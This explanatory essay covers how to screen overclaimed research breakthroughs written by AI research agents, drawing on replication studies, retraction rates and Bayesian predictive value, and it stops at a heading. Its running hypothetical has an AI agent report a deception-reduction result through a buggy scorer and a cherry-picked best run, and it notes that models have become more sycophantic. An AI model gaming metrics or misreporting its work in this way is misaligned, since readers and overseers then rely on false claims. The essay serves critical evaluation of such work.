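# Screening overclaimed breakthroughs when AI systems generate research at scale

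## What it means to screen a research claim

Screening a research claim means working out how far to believe it, and how much more checking it deserves, before other people rely on it. Journals, funders and laboratories have always done some of this, and they now have to do it for papers that AI systems write too. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or proofs and writes up the results with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses the term more broadly, for any system that is built on a language model and chooses its own next action in at least one stage of research, so a program that only generates ideas would qualify. The agents that matter most for screening are those that carry the work through to a manuscript.

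Ding and colleagues point out that the claim in a finished manuscript may rest on a weak baseline (a poorly performing older method chosen for comparison), a run nobody can repeat, a citation to a paper that does not exist, or one good result picked out of many attempts. These faults do the most damage when the paper announces a breakthrough, meaning a result that settles, or makes major progress on, a question its field considers important, such as a famous conjecture or how to keep AI systems from deceiving their developers. A breakthrough claim can fail because the result does not hold up or because it is less important than claimed.

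### Four kinds of overclaim

An overclaim is a claim that goes beyond what the work behind it supports. It can be about whether a result is true, how large it is, how new it is or how much it matters. To illustrate all four, suppose an AI agent writes a paper titled "Solving deception in language models", which reports that a new training method cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 2%.

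The result could be false if the scoring script counted every blank answer as honest, the new training made the model leave most answers blank, and the rate among real answers did not change. It could be true but smaller than stated if the agent trained the model ten times and reported the best run, while the average run lowers the rate only to 15%. The drop could be as large as the paper states but already known, because another group published the same method three years earlier under a different name. Or the drop could be real, large and new but have little bearing on the big question in the title, because the test was bluffing in a card game, which is weak evidence of whether a model would hide its plans from the people who train it.

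Each of the four faults needs its own check, because a paper can pass any three of the checks and fail the fourth. Rescoring the answers exposes the bug, repeating the training exposes the lucky run, and a literature search finds the earlier paper. Recognizing the problem with the card game requires understanding why deception worries people.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower notion, defining overstatement as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence warrants. It compares claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with the evidence in the body and scores each from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), because such claims are rarely outright false. Treating exaggeration as a matter of degree seems right. But the method doesn't check whether the evidence in the body is real or new, so a claim that faithfully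 summarizes an invented experiment could score 0, and so could one that presents a known result as new.

### What journals and repeat studies were built to do

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who read it and advise whether to publish. The practice is newer than its reputation suggests. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018), nineteenth-century learned societies hardly meant their reports on manuscripts as gatekeeping, and some reports served to make science more visible to the public. *Nature* adopted regular outside review only in 1973. Scholars still disagree about whether peer review should guard the integrity of the literature or was never meant to.

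Editors tend to claim little for peer review, at least after something has gone wrong. When *The Lancet* retracted a hydroxychloroquine paper that its editor, Richard Horton, called a fabrication, he maintained that peer review was never intended to detect outright deceit, according to the blog post *Surgisphere scandal* (2020). This describes how referees work, even if it sounds self-serving. In The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), the historian Melinda Baldwin explains that referees assume honesty, so they are unlikely to comb the data for signs of falsification. Her example is "When Contact Changes Minds", a political science paper that passed review at *Science*. Its problems came to light only when a graduate student tried to replicate its survey methods. Readers often expect more of peer review. In the survey *Do peer review models affect clinicians’ trust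 in journals?*, 152 of 178 junior doctors said that an important purpose of peer review was to check that researchers had conducted the work correctly.

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers can no longer rely on a paper. It corrects the record after publication, once somebody has found the fault, and it can be slow. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes journals taking years to open an investigation or act on its findings. So the absence of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper is sound, especially when the paper is new.

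Reproduction and replication come closer to testing the result itself. Fields use the two words inconsistently, sometimes in opposite senses. This section follows the usage in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data and code. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or, in computing, with a new implementation. The report lists four questions. Reproduction addresses the first two, whether the researchers laid out the data and analysis clearly enough for anyone to check and whether the data and analysis support the result. Replication addresses the other two, whether someone can find the result again in the same setting and whether it holds in a broader range of settings.

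Neither reproduction nor replication is enough to establish a research claim. If the scoring script in the invented paper counts blanks as honest, rerunning the script gives the same 2%. Replication would probably catch that bug, but the National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failure does not refute it, since chance or an uncontrolled variable can also cause a failure. Even a clean replication does not show whether the finding was new or worth having.

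### Why polish stopped signalling effort

Referees who cannot redo the work have to rely on shortcuts, and one of these used to be the quality of the writing. Someone who had spent months on a problem could usually describe it precisely, and a clean manuscript took weeks to prepare. Good prose was therefore fair evidence that a person had put in the time, though weak evidence that the result was true. A research agent can write the same prose whether the experiment worked, failed or never ran. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls the outcome "polished mediocrity", in which a hasty study with thin results reads as confidently as a genuine contribution.

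The best evidence that complex writing is no longer a reliable sign of quality comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before review) from three repositories, up to June 2024, and used a detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a proxy for quality. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without AI help, but a worse chance among papers with it. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

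This is a correlation, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a cause. Their detector reads only abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, particularly for preprints that had at most eighteen months to get published. The data concern people who used early chatbots as writing aids, not agents that do the whole study. Prose is probably no better a guide to an agent's work than to theirs, but the study did not test this.

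*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents on 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service, with three language models grading the results. Scores averaged 7.33 out of 10 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and all nine models scored higher on communication. The company behind the study also runs the service. No human scientists did the same tasks, so ordinary human work might show a similar gap. The scores suggest that a reader who judges an agent's work by its presentation will overrate it.

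*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued past 2022 with few detectable breaks. Scientific terms even grew denser, which the paper interprets as a sign that AI has not diluted the literature with slop. This is evidence against a general collapse in scientific writing, but much weaker evidence about whether the claims are true, because a literature full of convincing imitations could show the same rise in technical terms per page as one full of sound work.

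AI lets people write papers faster, as well as making them more polished. Before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, restricted people who went well above it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that monthly submissions have doubled in two years and that this limit is now "up for debate". Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who lose the old shortcuts will fall back on the author's reputation and institution. That would save time but disadvantage unknown authors whose claims are correct.

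### The steps of a screening process

The alternative is to check the work, ordering the checks so that the most demanding ones are reserved for the claims that need them. Triage means deciding how much checking each claim should get, and when. A full process has six steps, though many claims will not go through all of them.

Screening starts with intake, when someone writes down exactly what the paper asserts, keeping the measured result ("from 20% to 2% on this test") separate from the headline ("solving deception"). They also collect the code, data and logs, or note which of these are missing. Automatic checks come next because software can run them quickly on every submission. These check whether the cited papers exist, whether the number in the abstract matches the one in the results table, and whether the code starts.

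The reviewer then inspects the records, tracing the 2% back to the run that produced it. This recorded path, called the result's provenance, is often missing. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces that would let an outsider repeat a particular run.

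Rerunning the work takes more resources, since it needs computing time and sometimes a new implementation. It starts with reproduction and goes on to replication if the claim is important enough. Expert judgement comes late because it is the scarcest resource and because only it can settle whether the result is new and whether it bears on the question in the title. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents wrote follow-ups to scientists' own papers, graded integrity (is the work free of fabrication and unverifiable claims?), completeness (is there enough to grade?) and sufficiency (does it meet the standard the scientist set?) separately. None of the 135 graded papers met all three conditions. Separate grades are useful whatever the failure rate, because an honest and complete paper can still fail to support its headline claim.

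In the last step, a reviewer should be able to accept the claim, accept a narrower version, reject it, or leave it open. Journals have an option similar to the last one, the expression of concern, which is a notice used when doubts are credible but there is too little information to settle them. Leaving a claim open matters because a claim can fail a check due to the check's own limits. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that tried to match numbers in agents' papers to the agents' own files. Most of the claims it could not certify turned out to be traceable.

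### Two errors and who pays for them

A screener can go wrong by accepting a false claim or by dismissing a true one. Accepting a false claim mostly harms the people who later rely on it. The National Academies describe a group in the 1990s that reported carbon nanotubes able to store enough hydrogen to meet a US government target. Other researchers spent time trying to replicate the values and could not. In AI safety the harm could be greater. A developer who releases a model because of the invented deception paper passes the risk on to users who have never heard of the paper.

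When a screener dismisses a true claim, the author loses credit and others lose a result they would have used. This loss is hard to see because nobody publishes a list of the discoveries that reviewers rejected. The National Academies note the risk of missing a discovery by rejecting outlying data without further investigation, and a real breakthrough is quite likely to look like an outlier. Reviewers also have a personal reason to reject papers, because a false one they accept can embarrass them by name, while a true one they turn down usually disappears. Authors, by contrast, have a reason to overstate their results, because jobs and grants depend on important findings.

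Two numbers measure how often a check dismisses true claims and accepts false ones. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the check passes, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. (People who build error detectors often swap the two terms because they treat the error as the thing to find.) *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and check papers. The first version of its automatic scorer flagged the one number that was wrong, but it also flagged 157 of the 528 numbers that people had judged correct. If each number counts as a claim, the scorer's specificity was 100%, based on only one false claim, and its sensitivity was about 70%. Most of the false alarms were numbers missing from the scorer's answer key.

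How confident we can be in a claim that passes a check also depends on the base rate, the share of claims of that kind that are true. Suppose a check wrongly passes one false claim in ten. If most incoming claims are true, few of the claims that pass will be false. But if only one in a hundred is true, the same check will pass far more false claims than true ones.

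## How often bold research claims fail

No one has directly measured how often breakthrough claims fail. That would require checking whether each claim in a random sample was true, which can cost as much as the original research. Researchers have only partial measures: how many papers journals retract, how many findings other teams can repeat, and how many published findings about AI models still hold for newer models. The failure rates range from about 0.1% to almost 90%, largely because the measures count different things.

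### Retractions

Journals retract roughly one paper in a thousand. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counted retractions among papers published from 1992 to 2021. Journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers from 2021, and the share had doubled about every 5.6 years. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a different database and found an average of 0.12% for papers from 2000 to 2024. It found 0.43% for papers from 2022 alone, a figure inflated by mass retractions at one publisher, Hindawi.

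The figures for recent years will rise further, since Venturini and colleagues put the median delay before a retraction at about two years.

Even after the delay, the retraction rate is only a lower bound on the error rate, because a journal retracts a paper only if somebody finds a fault, reports it and persuades an editor. On PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, readers have flagged concerns about more than 9,000 papers on non-coding RNA (genetic molecules that carry no instructions for making proteins). According to Zhou and colleagues, journals have retracted about 3,000 of them. Not every flagged paper is wrong, but some of the other 6,000 probably are.

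The retraction rate is even lower for preprints, and it is only a lower bound on how many fail. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* (Avissar-Whiting, 2022) looked for retractions of work posted on three large preprint servers and found 30, or 0.01% of everything posted there. The method could find a retraction only if the server had linked the preprint to a journal version, and only about 39% of the preprints had such a link. False claims that never reached a journal could not be counted. Retraction is also slow, and many of the preprints were too recent for it to have happened yet. Only 11 of the 30 carried a clear notice that the journal had retracted the later version, so someone reading the other 19 would not have known.

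Retraction rates are only an approximate floor on how often claims fail, because journals also retract papers whose conclusions may be correct. In 18 of the 30 cases, Avissar-Whiting judged that the reason for retraction undermined the conclusions. Reasons in the other cases included plagiarism and missing ethics approval. A high retraction rate also doesn't prove that a field is unusually unreliable. Zhou and colleagues report rates of 0.34% for computer science and 0.035% for physics, but they warn that a field may retract more papers because its members look harder for problems.

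### What happened when people repeated the work

In replication projects, researchers choose a set of published findings and test them again without waiting for a complaint. The best known, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unusual if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did, and effects across the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

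Social science experiments published in the most prestigious general science journals also often fail to replicate. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen of the 21 (62%) gave a significant effect in the same direction. The effects were again about half the original size on average.

The lowest confirmation rate comes from cancer research. Begley and Ellis (2012) reported that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers before building drug programs on them, and succeeded with six (11%). The team deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, so the figure is unusually relevant to breakthrough claims. But it is also hard to use, because the article didn't name the papers or give the data, so outsiders could not check the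 result.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, did similar work publicly. Its researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-profile papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors, some of whom did not help. In the completed experiments, the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. The team judged the effects by five criteria, and 46% of them met more criteria than they failed.

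Newer projects have mostly confirmed this picture. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of 47 biomedical experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to find out how well people and machines can judge the credibility of research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies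 to 0.10 in the replications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Tyner and colleagues drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but they could complete a replication only where a team with the right skills was willing and the study was affordable. The replicated papers were therefore not a fully random sample, and it is hard to guess which way this biases the result. Expensive studies might be more careful than cheap ones, or just harder to contradict.

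SCORE also tested whether findings hold up when researchers reanalyze the original data, as the Center for Open Science summarizes in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in one sample. When researchers reran the analyses of 143 papers, they reproduced the published result precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. Where the original authors had shared both data and code, the share reproduced precisely rose to 77%. Separately, at least five analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought reasonable. About a quarter of these reanalyses did not support the original conclusion, although only 2% pointed to the opposite effect.

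Language models have since made reproduction much cheaper. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun 4,452 sets of data and code from articles in five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A mismatch in an appendix is enough to count an article, even if its main finding is unaffected, so this rate is not directly comparable with SCORE's figures, which look far better. A flag means only that the article's printed results and the code's output seem to differ, not that the finding is false.

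There is little evidence on whether bold claims fail more often than ordinary ones. Amgen's scientists chose studies for their novelty and had the lowest replication rate of all. Camerer and colleagues chose studies from the most selective journals and had a higher rate than the psychology project, though their large samples may account for some of the difference. I would conclude only that publication in a famous journal is not a reason to skip the checks.

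### Why a failed replication does not show that a claim is false

SCORE's 49% success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, so it doesn't mean that about half of the claims were true and half false. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The strictest measure required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a real effect that was much smaller than first reported would fail. The most generous pooled the original data with the new data, so the original data counted toward confirming the original claim.

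Replications can also fail by chance. The median replication in SCORE had a sample of 545. By a standard approximation, a study of that size will almost never miss a correlation of 0.25, the median in the original papers, but it will miss a correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. So some of SCORE's failed replications probably tested real effects that were smaller than the original papers reported.

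A replication can also test something slightly different from the original. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it years later has to choose between Obama and the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, which may be unknown. If the new study finds nothing, the original claim might be false, it might have been true only of a popular new president, or the replicating team might have made a mistake.

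Nor does a successful replication rule out a flaw that both studies share, such as a faulty questionnaire.

The SCORE replications show more clearly that published effects are usually too large. The replication found a smaller effect than the original for 80% of the papers where the comparison was possible. Part of the shrinkage arises because the project included only positive results. A study is more likely to get a positive result when luck has pushed its estimate upward, so a repeat without that luck will tend to find a smaller effect. The effect from the lucky run in the invented deception paper would shrink for the same reason. A screener with time for only one adjustment should probably reduce the claimed effect size before doubting that the effect exists.

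### Findings about AI that expire

Even a correct finding about language models may not hold three years later, because developers keep replacing the models, whereas a correct finding about human memory or a type of tumor should. To measure how quickly findings about language models stop holding, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited ones, each on the same 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

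A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. One of the expired findings came from a 2023 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. In that study, 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent a citation, though some still do.

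The 44% is the share of findings that no longer describe current models, not the share that were false when published. The 2023 researchers, for example, were right that GPT-3.5 made up its references, and it made sense to rely on their result that year.

Most of the expired findings concern things that models used to be bad at, such as counting letters in a word or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Developers wanted to fix these failures, and they have. Findings about models' preferences and judgments have lasted better. Models that grade other models' work favor their own output more than they did in the original study, and models have become more likely to praise whatever the user seems to like. Still, some alignment research has expired too, including six of the eleven findings on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception.

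Gubailovsky's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), says the effects that expired lasted about 16 months on average. Models' habit of overthinking simple arithmetic disappeared about six weeks after researchers described it, while a tendency to stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The 50 findings are famous and not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to the thousands of AI papers that few people cite.

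Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 comparative studies of language models, mostly journal articles, and found that the typical model was 474 days old when the study came out. For 2024, the median age was 504 days in journal articles and 226 days in preprints. Journal review may improve a paper about a language model, but the model tends to be older by the time the paper appears.

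Testing an old model does no harm if the authors name it and claim nothing about other models. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) discusses an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner has no complaint about the design, and the authors acknowledge the limitation in their discussion, but their general claim covers models they never tested. This kind of overclaim is common in AI research and easy to fix by including the model's name and the date in the claim. For the invented paper on deception, that would mean recording that the method worked on one particular model and leaving open whether it works on that model's successor.

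### Three claims that collapsed

One famous claim that failed concerned a material called LK-99. In July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted preprints saying that it conducted electricity with no resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Physicists had wanted such a superconductor for decades. The evidence included a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a sharp drop in resistance at around 104 °C.

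The preprints gave a recipe, and laboratories in several countries tried it at once. Some noticed that the samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity that changes structure near 104 °C, which makes its resistance drop without superconductivity. Others showed that ordinary magnetism could explain the half-floating. A team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then made pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators. By mid-August, less than four weeks after the announcement, few specialists still believed the claim.

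*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, lasted longer. It appeared in late 2024 and described how a large company's laboratory introduced an AI tool to more than a thousand scientists. Those who got the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials. Two of the most respected economists at MIT praised the paper, and newspapers covered it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the laboratory and the technology with the two economists, who could not resolve them and took them to the university. In May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the research itself, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its review, so outsiders still don't know exactly what it found.

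MIT issued its statement about six months after the paper appeared. Nobody could test the claim the way laboratories had tested LK-99, because the company was anonymous and the data were private. The problem was noticed by someone who knew enough about materials science to find the story odd. The economists who first read the paper mostly lacked that knowledge.

The third claim, that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning, came from a meta-analysis that combined the results of 51 earlier studies. A Springer Nature journal published it in May 2025 and retracted it on 22 April 2026 over "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. By then it had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers.

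Soon after publication, Ilkka Tuomi, the chief scientist of a research company, warned that the paper seemed to combine studies of different kinds of students and different teaching methods, which makes an average hard to interpret. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh questioned whether researchers could have finished enough rigorous studies in the short time since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Neither objection required private data or a laboratory. The journal retracted the paper only after a delay, during which people kept citing it. The retraction removes this paper's evidence, but ChatGPT may still help some students learn.

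We can't estimate how often bold research claims fail from three cases that became famous because they failed. The cases do suggest that how quickly a false claim is exposed depends less on how wrong it is than on whether outsiders can test it and whether anyone in authority acts on what they find.

### Choosing a reference class

To use a base rate, a screener has to choose which group of claims to compare a claim with. Every claim belongs to many groups, and their failure rates can be very different. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

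For example, before the paper on ChatGPT and learning was retracted, a reader could have looked up its chance of retraction in the data of Zhou and colleagues. The retraction rate is 0.12% among all papers and 0.34% in computer science. It is about 9% in human-computer interaction, a branch of computer science, and about 35% in AI-enhanced learning, a small topic within that branch. A reader could defend any of these four groups as the right one to use, yet the highest rate is almost 300 times the lowest.

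The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That would favor the 35%. But about 94% of the retracted papers in human-computer interaction involved fake peer review, in which someone arranges for a sham referee to approve the paper, so the high rate mostly reflects organized fraud that journals discovered within a few years. Nothing in the reports about the ChatGPT paper suggests that it was part of this fraud, so the 35% may be a poor guide to it even though the topic is a close match.

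The choice of reference class can also lead a screener to dismiss a true claim. No claim of a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure had held up before LK-99, so LK-99's base rate in that class was near zero. Claims of a new record temperature for superconductivity have done much better. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity well above the record temperature in a ceramic, where few physicists expected to find it. Other laboratories confirmed the result within months, and the two won the Nobel Prize the next year. A screener who judged their paper only as a "surprising claim about superconductors" would have missed one of the most important discoveries in the field. The low base rate was a good reason to doubt LK-99, but tests on pure crystals settled the question.

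A reference class can also go out of date. Someone who judged an AI system's proof of a famous conjecture by the record of such claims up to 2025 would now be far too skeptical, because true results of this kind have become much more common. The projects on human research are an uncertain guide to claims from research agents in any field, because the work they sampled was done by people and, in most cases, had already passed peer review.

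The invented paper on deception could go into several of these groups. If we took retractions as the measure of falsehood, we would start out about 99.9% confident in it, which is absurd for an unreviewed claim to have solved a major problem. Judging by SCORE, a replication would have about even odds of succeeding, and judging by Amgen's experience with strikingly new results, about a one in nine chance. Reviewers can pick whichever group supports the opinion they already have of the paper, so it helps to choose the group before reading the results.

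It also helps to choose more than one reference class. The screener can run the formula that turns a base rate into a probability with both a high and a low rate, and see whether the decision changes. If the paper deserves an expensive replication both at one in nine and at even odds, the screener doesn't need to settle which class is right. If the decision does change, it is usually more useful to check the paper itself again than to argue about which papers it resembles.

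## Working out how far to believe a claim that has passed a check

### A single check

Passing a check makes a claim more likely to be true, but the claim can still be more likely false than true. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are true, and a check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The check passes nine of the 10 true claims and 5% of the 990 false ones, which is about 50. Only nine of the roughly 59 claims that pass are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a claim is true given that it passed, is about 15%.

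Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all claims that are true and pass, and the bottom is that share plus the share that are false and pass.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so here they start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio (also called the Bayes factor), which is how often true claims pass divided by how often false ones do. For this check it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The new odds are 18 to 99, which again gives a 15% chance that the claim is true.

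About 941 claims fail the check, and only one of them is true. A screener who rejects them all will almost never be wrong about a particular claim, but will lose a tenth of the discoveries.

When true claims are rare, the PPV depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only from 15% to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 48%. But distinguishing a specificity of 95% from one of 99% requires testing the check on hundreds of claims already known to be false.

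*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares two checks on software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from their brain activity. The first is whether the picture looks realistic. In the paper's illustrative figures, a genuine reconstruction passes 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because the image generator produces realistic pictures either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a pass is very weak evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. The second check is whether the picture is good enough to identify the right image among 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction passes 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90. If 1 claim in 100 is true to begin with, passing the realism check leaves the probability at about 1%, while passing the identification check raises it to 48%. Good prose in a research agent's paper is also weak evidence, because the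 agent can write well whether or not its claim is true.

### Ioannidis's formula

The best-known use of this calculation is by Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He treated a test of statistical significance as the check and asked how many of the findings that pass it are true. *R* is the odds that a tested relationship is real, before the study. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance that the study detects a real relationship, so it corresponds to sensitivity. The significance level α, usually 0.05, is the chance of a positive result when there is no relationship, so it corresponds to 1 − specificity. Then

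PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

With *R* at 1/99, power at 0.90 and α at 0.05, this again gives 15%. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the formula amounts to multiplying *R* by (1 − β)/α.

Ioannidis then added a term for bias. He defined *u* as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but end up reported as one anyway, through selective reporting, manipulation or poor design. The formula becomes

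PPV = [(1 − β)R + uβR] / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

If *u* is 10% in our example, the share of false claims that pass rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the PPV drops from 15% to 6%. Ioannidis calculated the PPV using values he thought typical of various kinds of medical research. It was 85% for a large, well-run trial of a treatment with even odds of working, but below 50% for most other designs, which explains his title.

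Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected in the same journal that this was no proof, and gave the details in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*. They agreed that more findings are false than many readers suspect, but argued that the model discards evidence by treating every significant result alike, whether the p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if there is no effect) is 0.04 or 0.0001. In a study with 80% power, that limits the Bayes factor to 16. A bias of 10% cuts it to 5.7, and a bias of 30% to 2.6. With evidence that weak, an unlikely hypothesis stays unlikely whatever the study finds, so the conclusion mostly restates the assumption that most hypotheses are false.

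They also objected that *u* lumps together practices that do different amounts of harm. Suppose a trial finds that a heart drug does not reduce deaths but clearly improves heart function. A report that emphasizes heart function is selective, but its claim about heart function may well be true. A report that invents a reduction in deaths is much worse, but the model penalizes both in the same way.

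In his reply (2007), Ioannidis noted that his equations accept any significance level, and argued that even without bias, the PPV would probably stay below 50% for most research outside large randomized trials. He also showed that the PPV cannot exceed 1 − u/(R + u), where u is the bias and R is the prior odds, however powerful the study and however strict the test. A finding can therefore be more likely true than false only if the bias is smaller than the prior odds.

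Goodman and Greenland seem right that the formula can't show that most findings are false, because the answer depends on values of *R* and *u* that nobody had measured well. Replication rates are better evidence on that question. But the ceiling that bias puts on the PPV matters a great deal for screening. In our example, a bias of 10% would keep the PPV below about 9% even if the test never made a mistake. If a false claim can pass because someone made up the data or because the scoring script has a bug, stronger statistics from the same data and script will not help, so the screener has to check both.

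### Adding a second check

A second check can help a lot. Suppose the 59 claims that passed go through another check of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. It passes about eight of the nine true claims and between two and three of the 50 false ones, which raises the PPV from 15% to about 77%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made a similar point in response to Ioannidis, that a little replication raises the PPV of a finding. However, the two checks together reject about two of the 10 true claims.

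But suppose the second check tends to miss the same errors as the first and passes half of the remaining false claims. About eight true claims and 25 false ones get through, so the PPV is only about 25%. Both versions of the second check could have the same 95% specificity when tested alone on fresh claims. The PPV here depends on how often the second check passes false claims that the first has already passed.

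AI judges, meaning language models that grade papers or other work, do share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges:

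effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

By the formula, ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They still had the most accurate majority vote of any group on that test, so correlated judges can be accurate, but counting their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence overstates its weight.

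*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to point the other way. In that study, three leading models checked agents' work against lists of requirements, and the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. However, an overlap this low can still be higher than chance would produce. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either gets wrong. An overlap of 16% would then be about three times what independence predicts. The two studies also used different tasks, so the correlation probably has to be measured for each kind of claim.

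Using a different model for the second check may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was also small and had only one author.

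Checking different things probably helps more. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that processing data cannot add information about the world beyond what the original data contain. An invented experiment can fool two judges if both read only the manuscript. A check that goes back to the raw data, or collects new data, is more likely to make different mistakes from theirs. A screener can test how independent two checks are by running both on a small set of claims whose truth is known and counting how many of the false claims that pass one also pass the other.

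### More claims and more attempts

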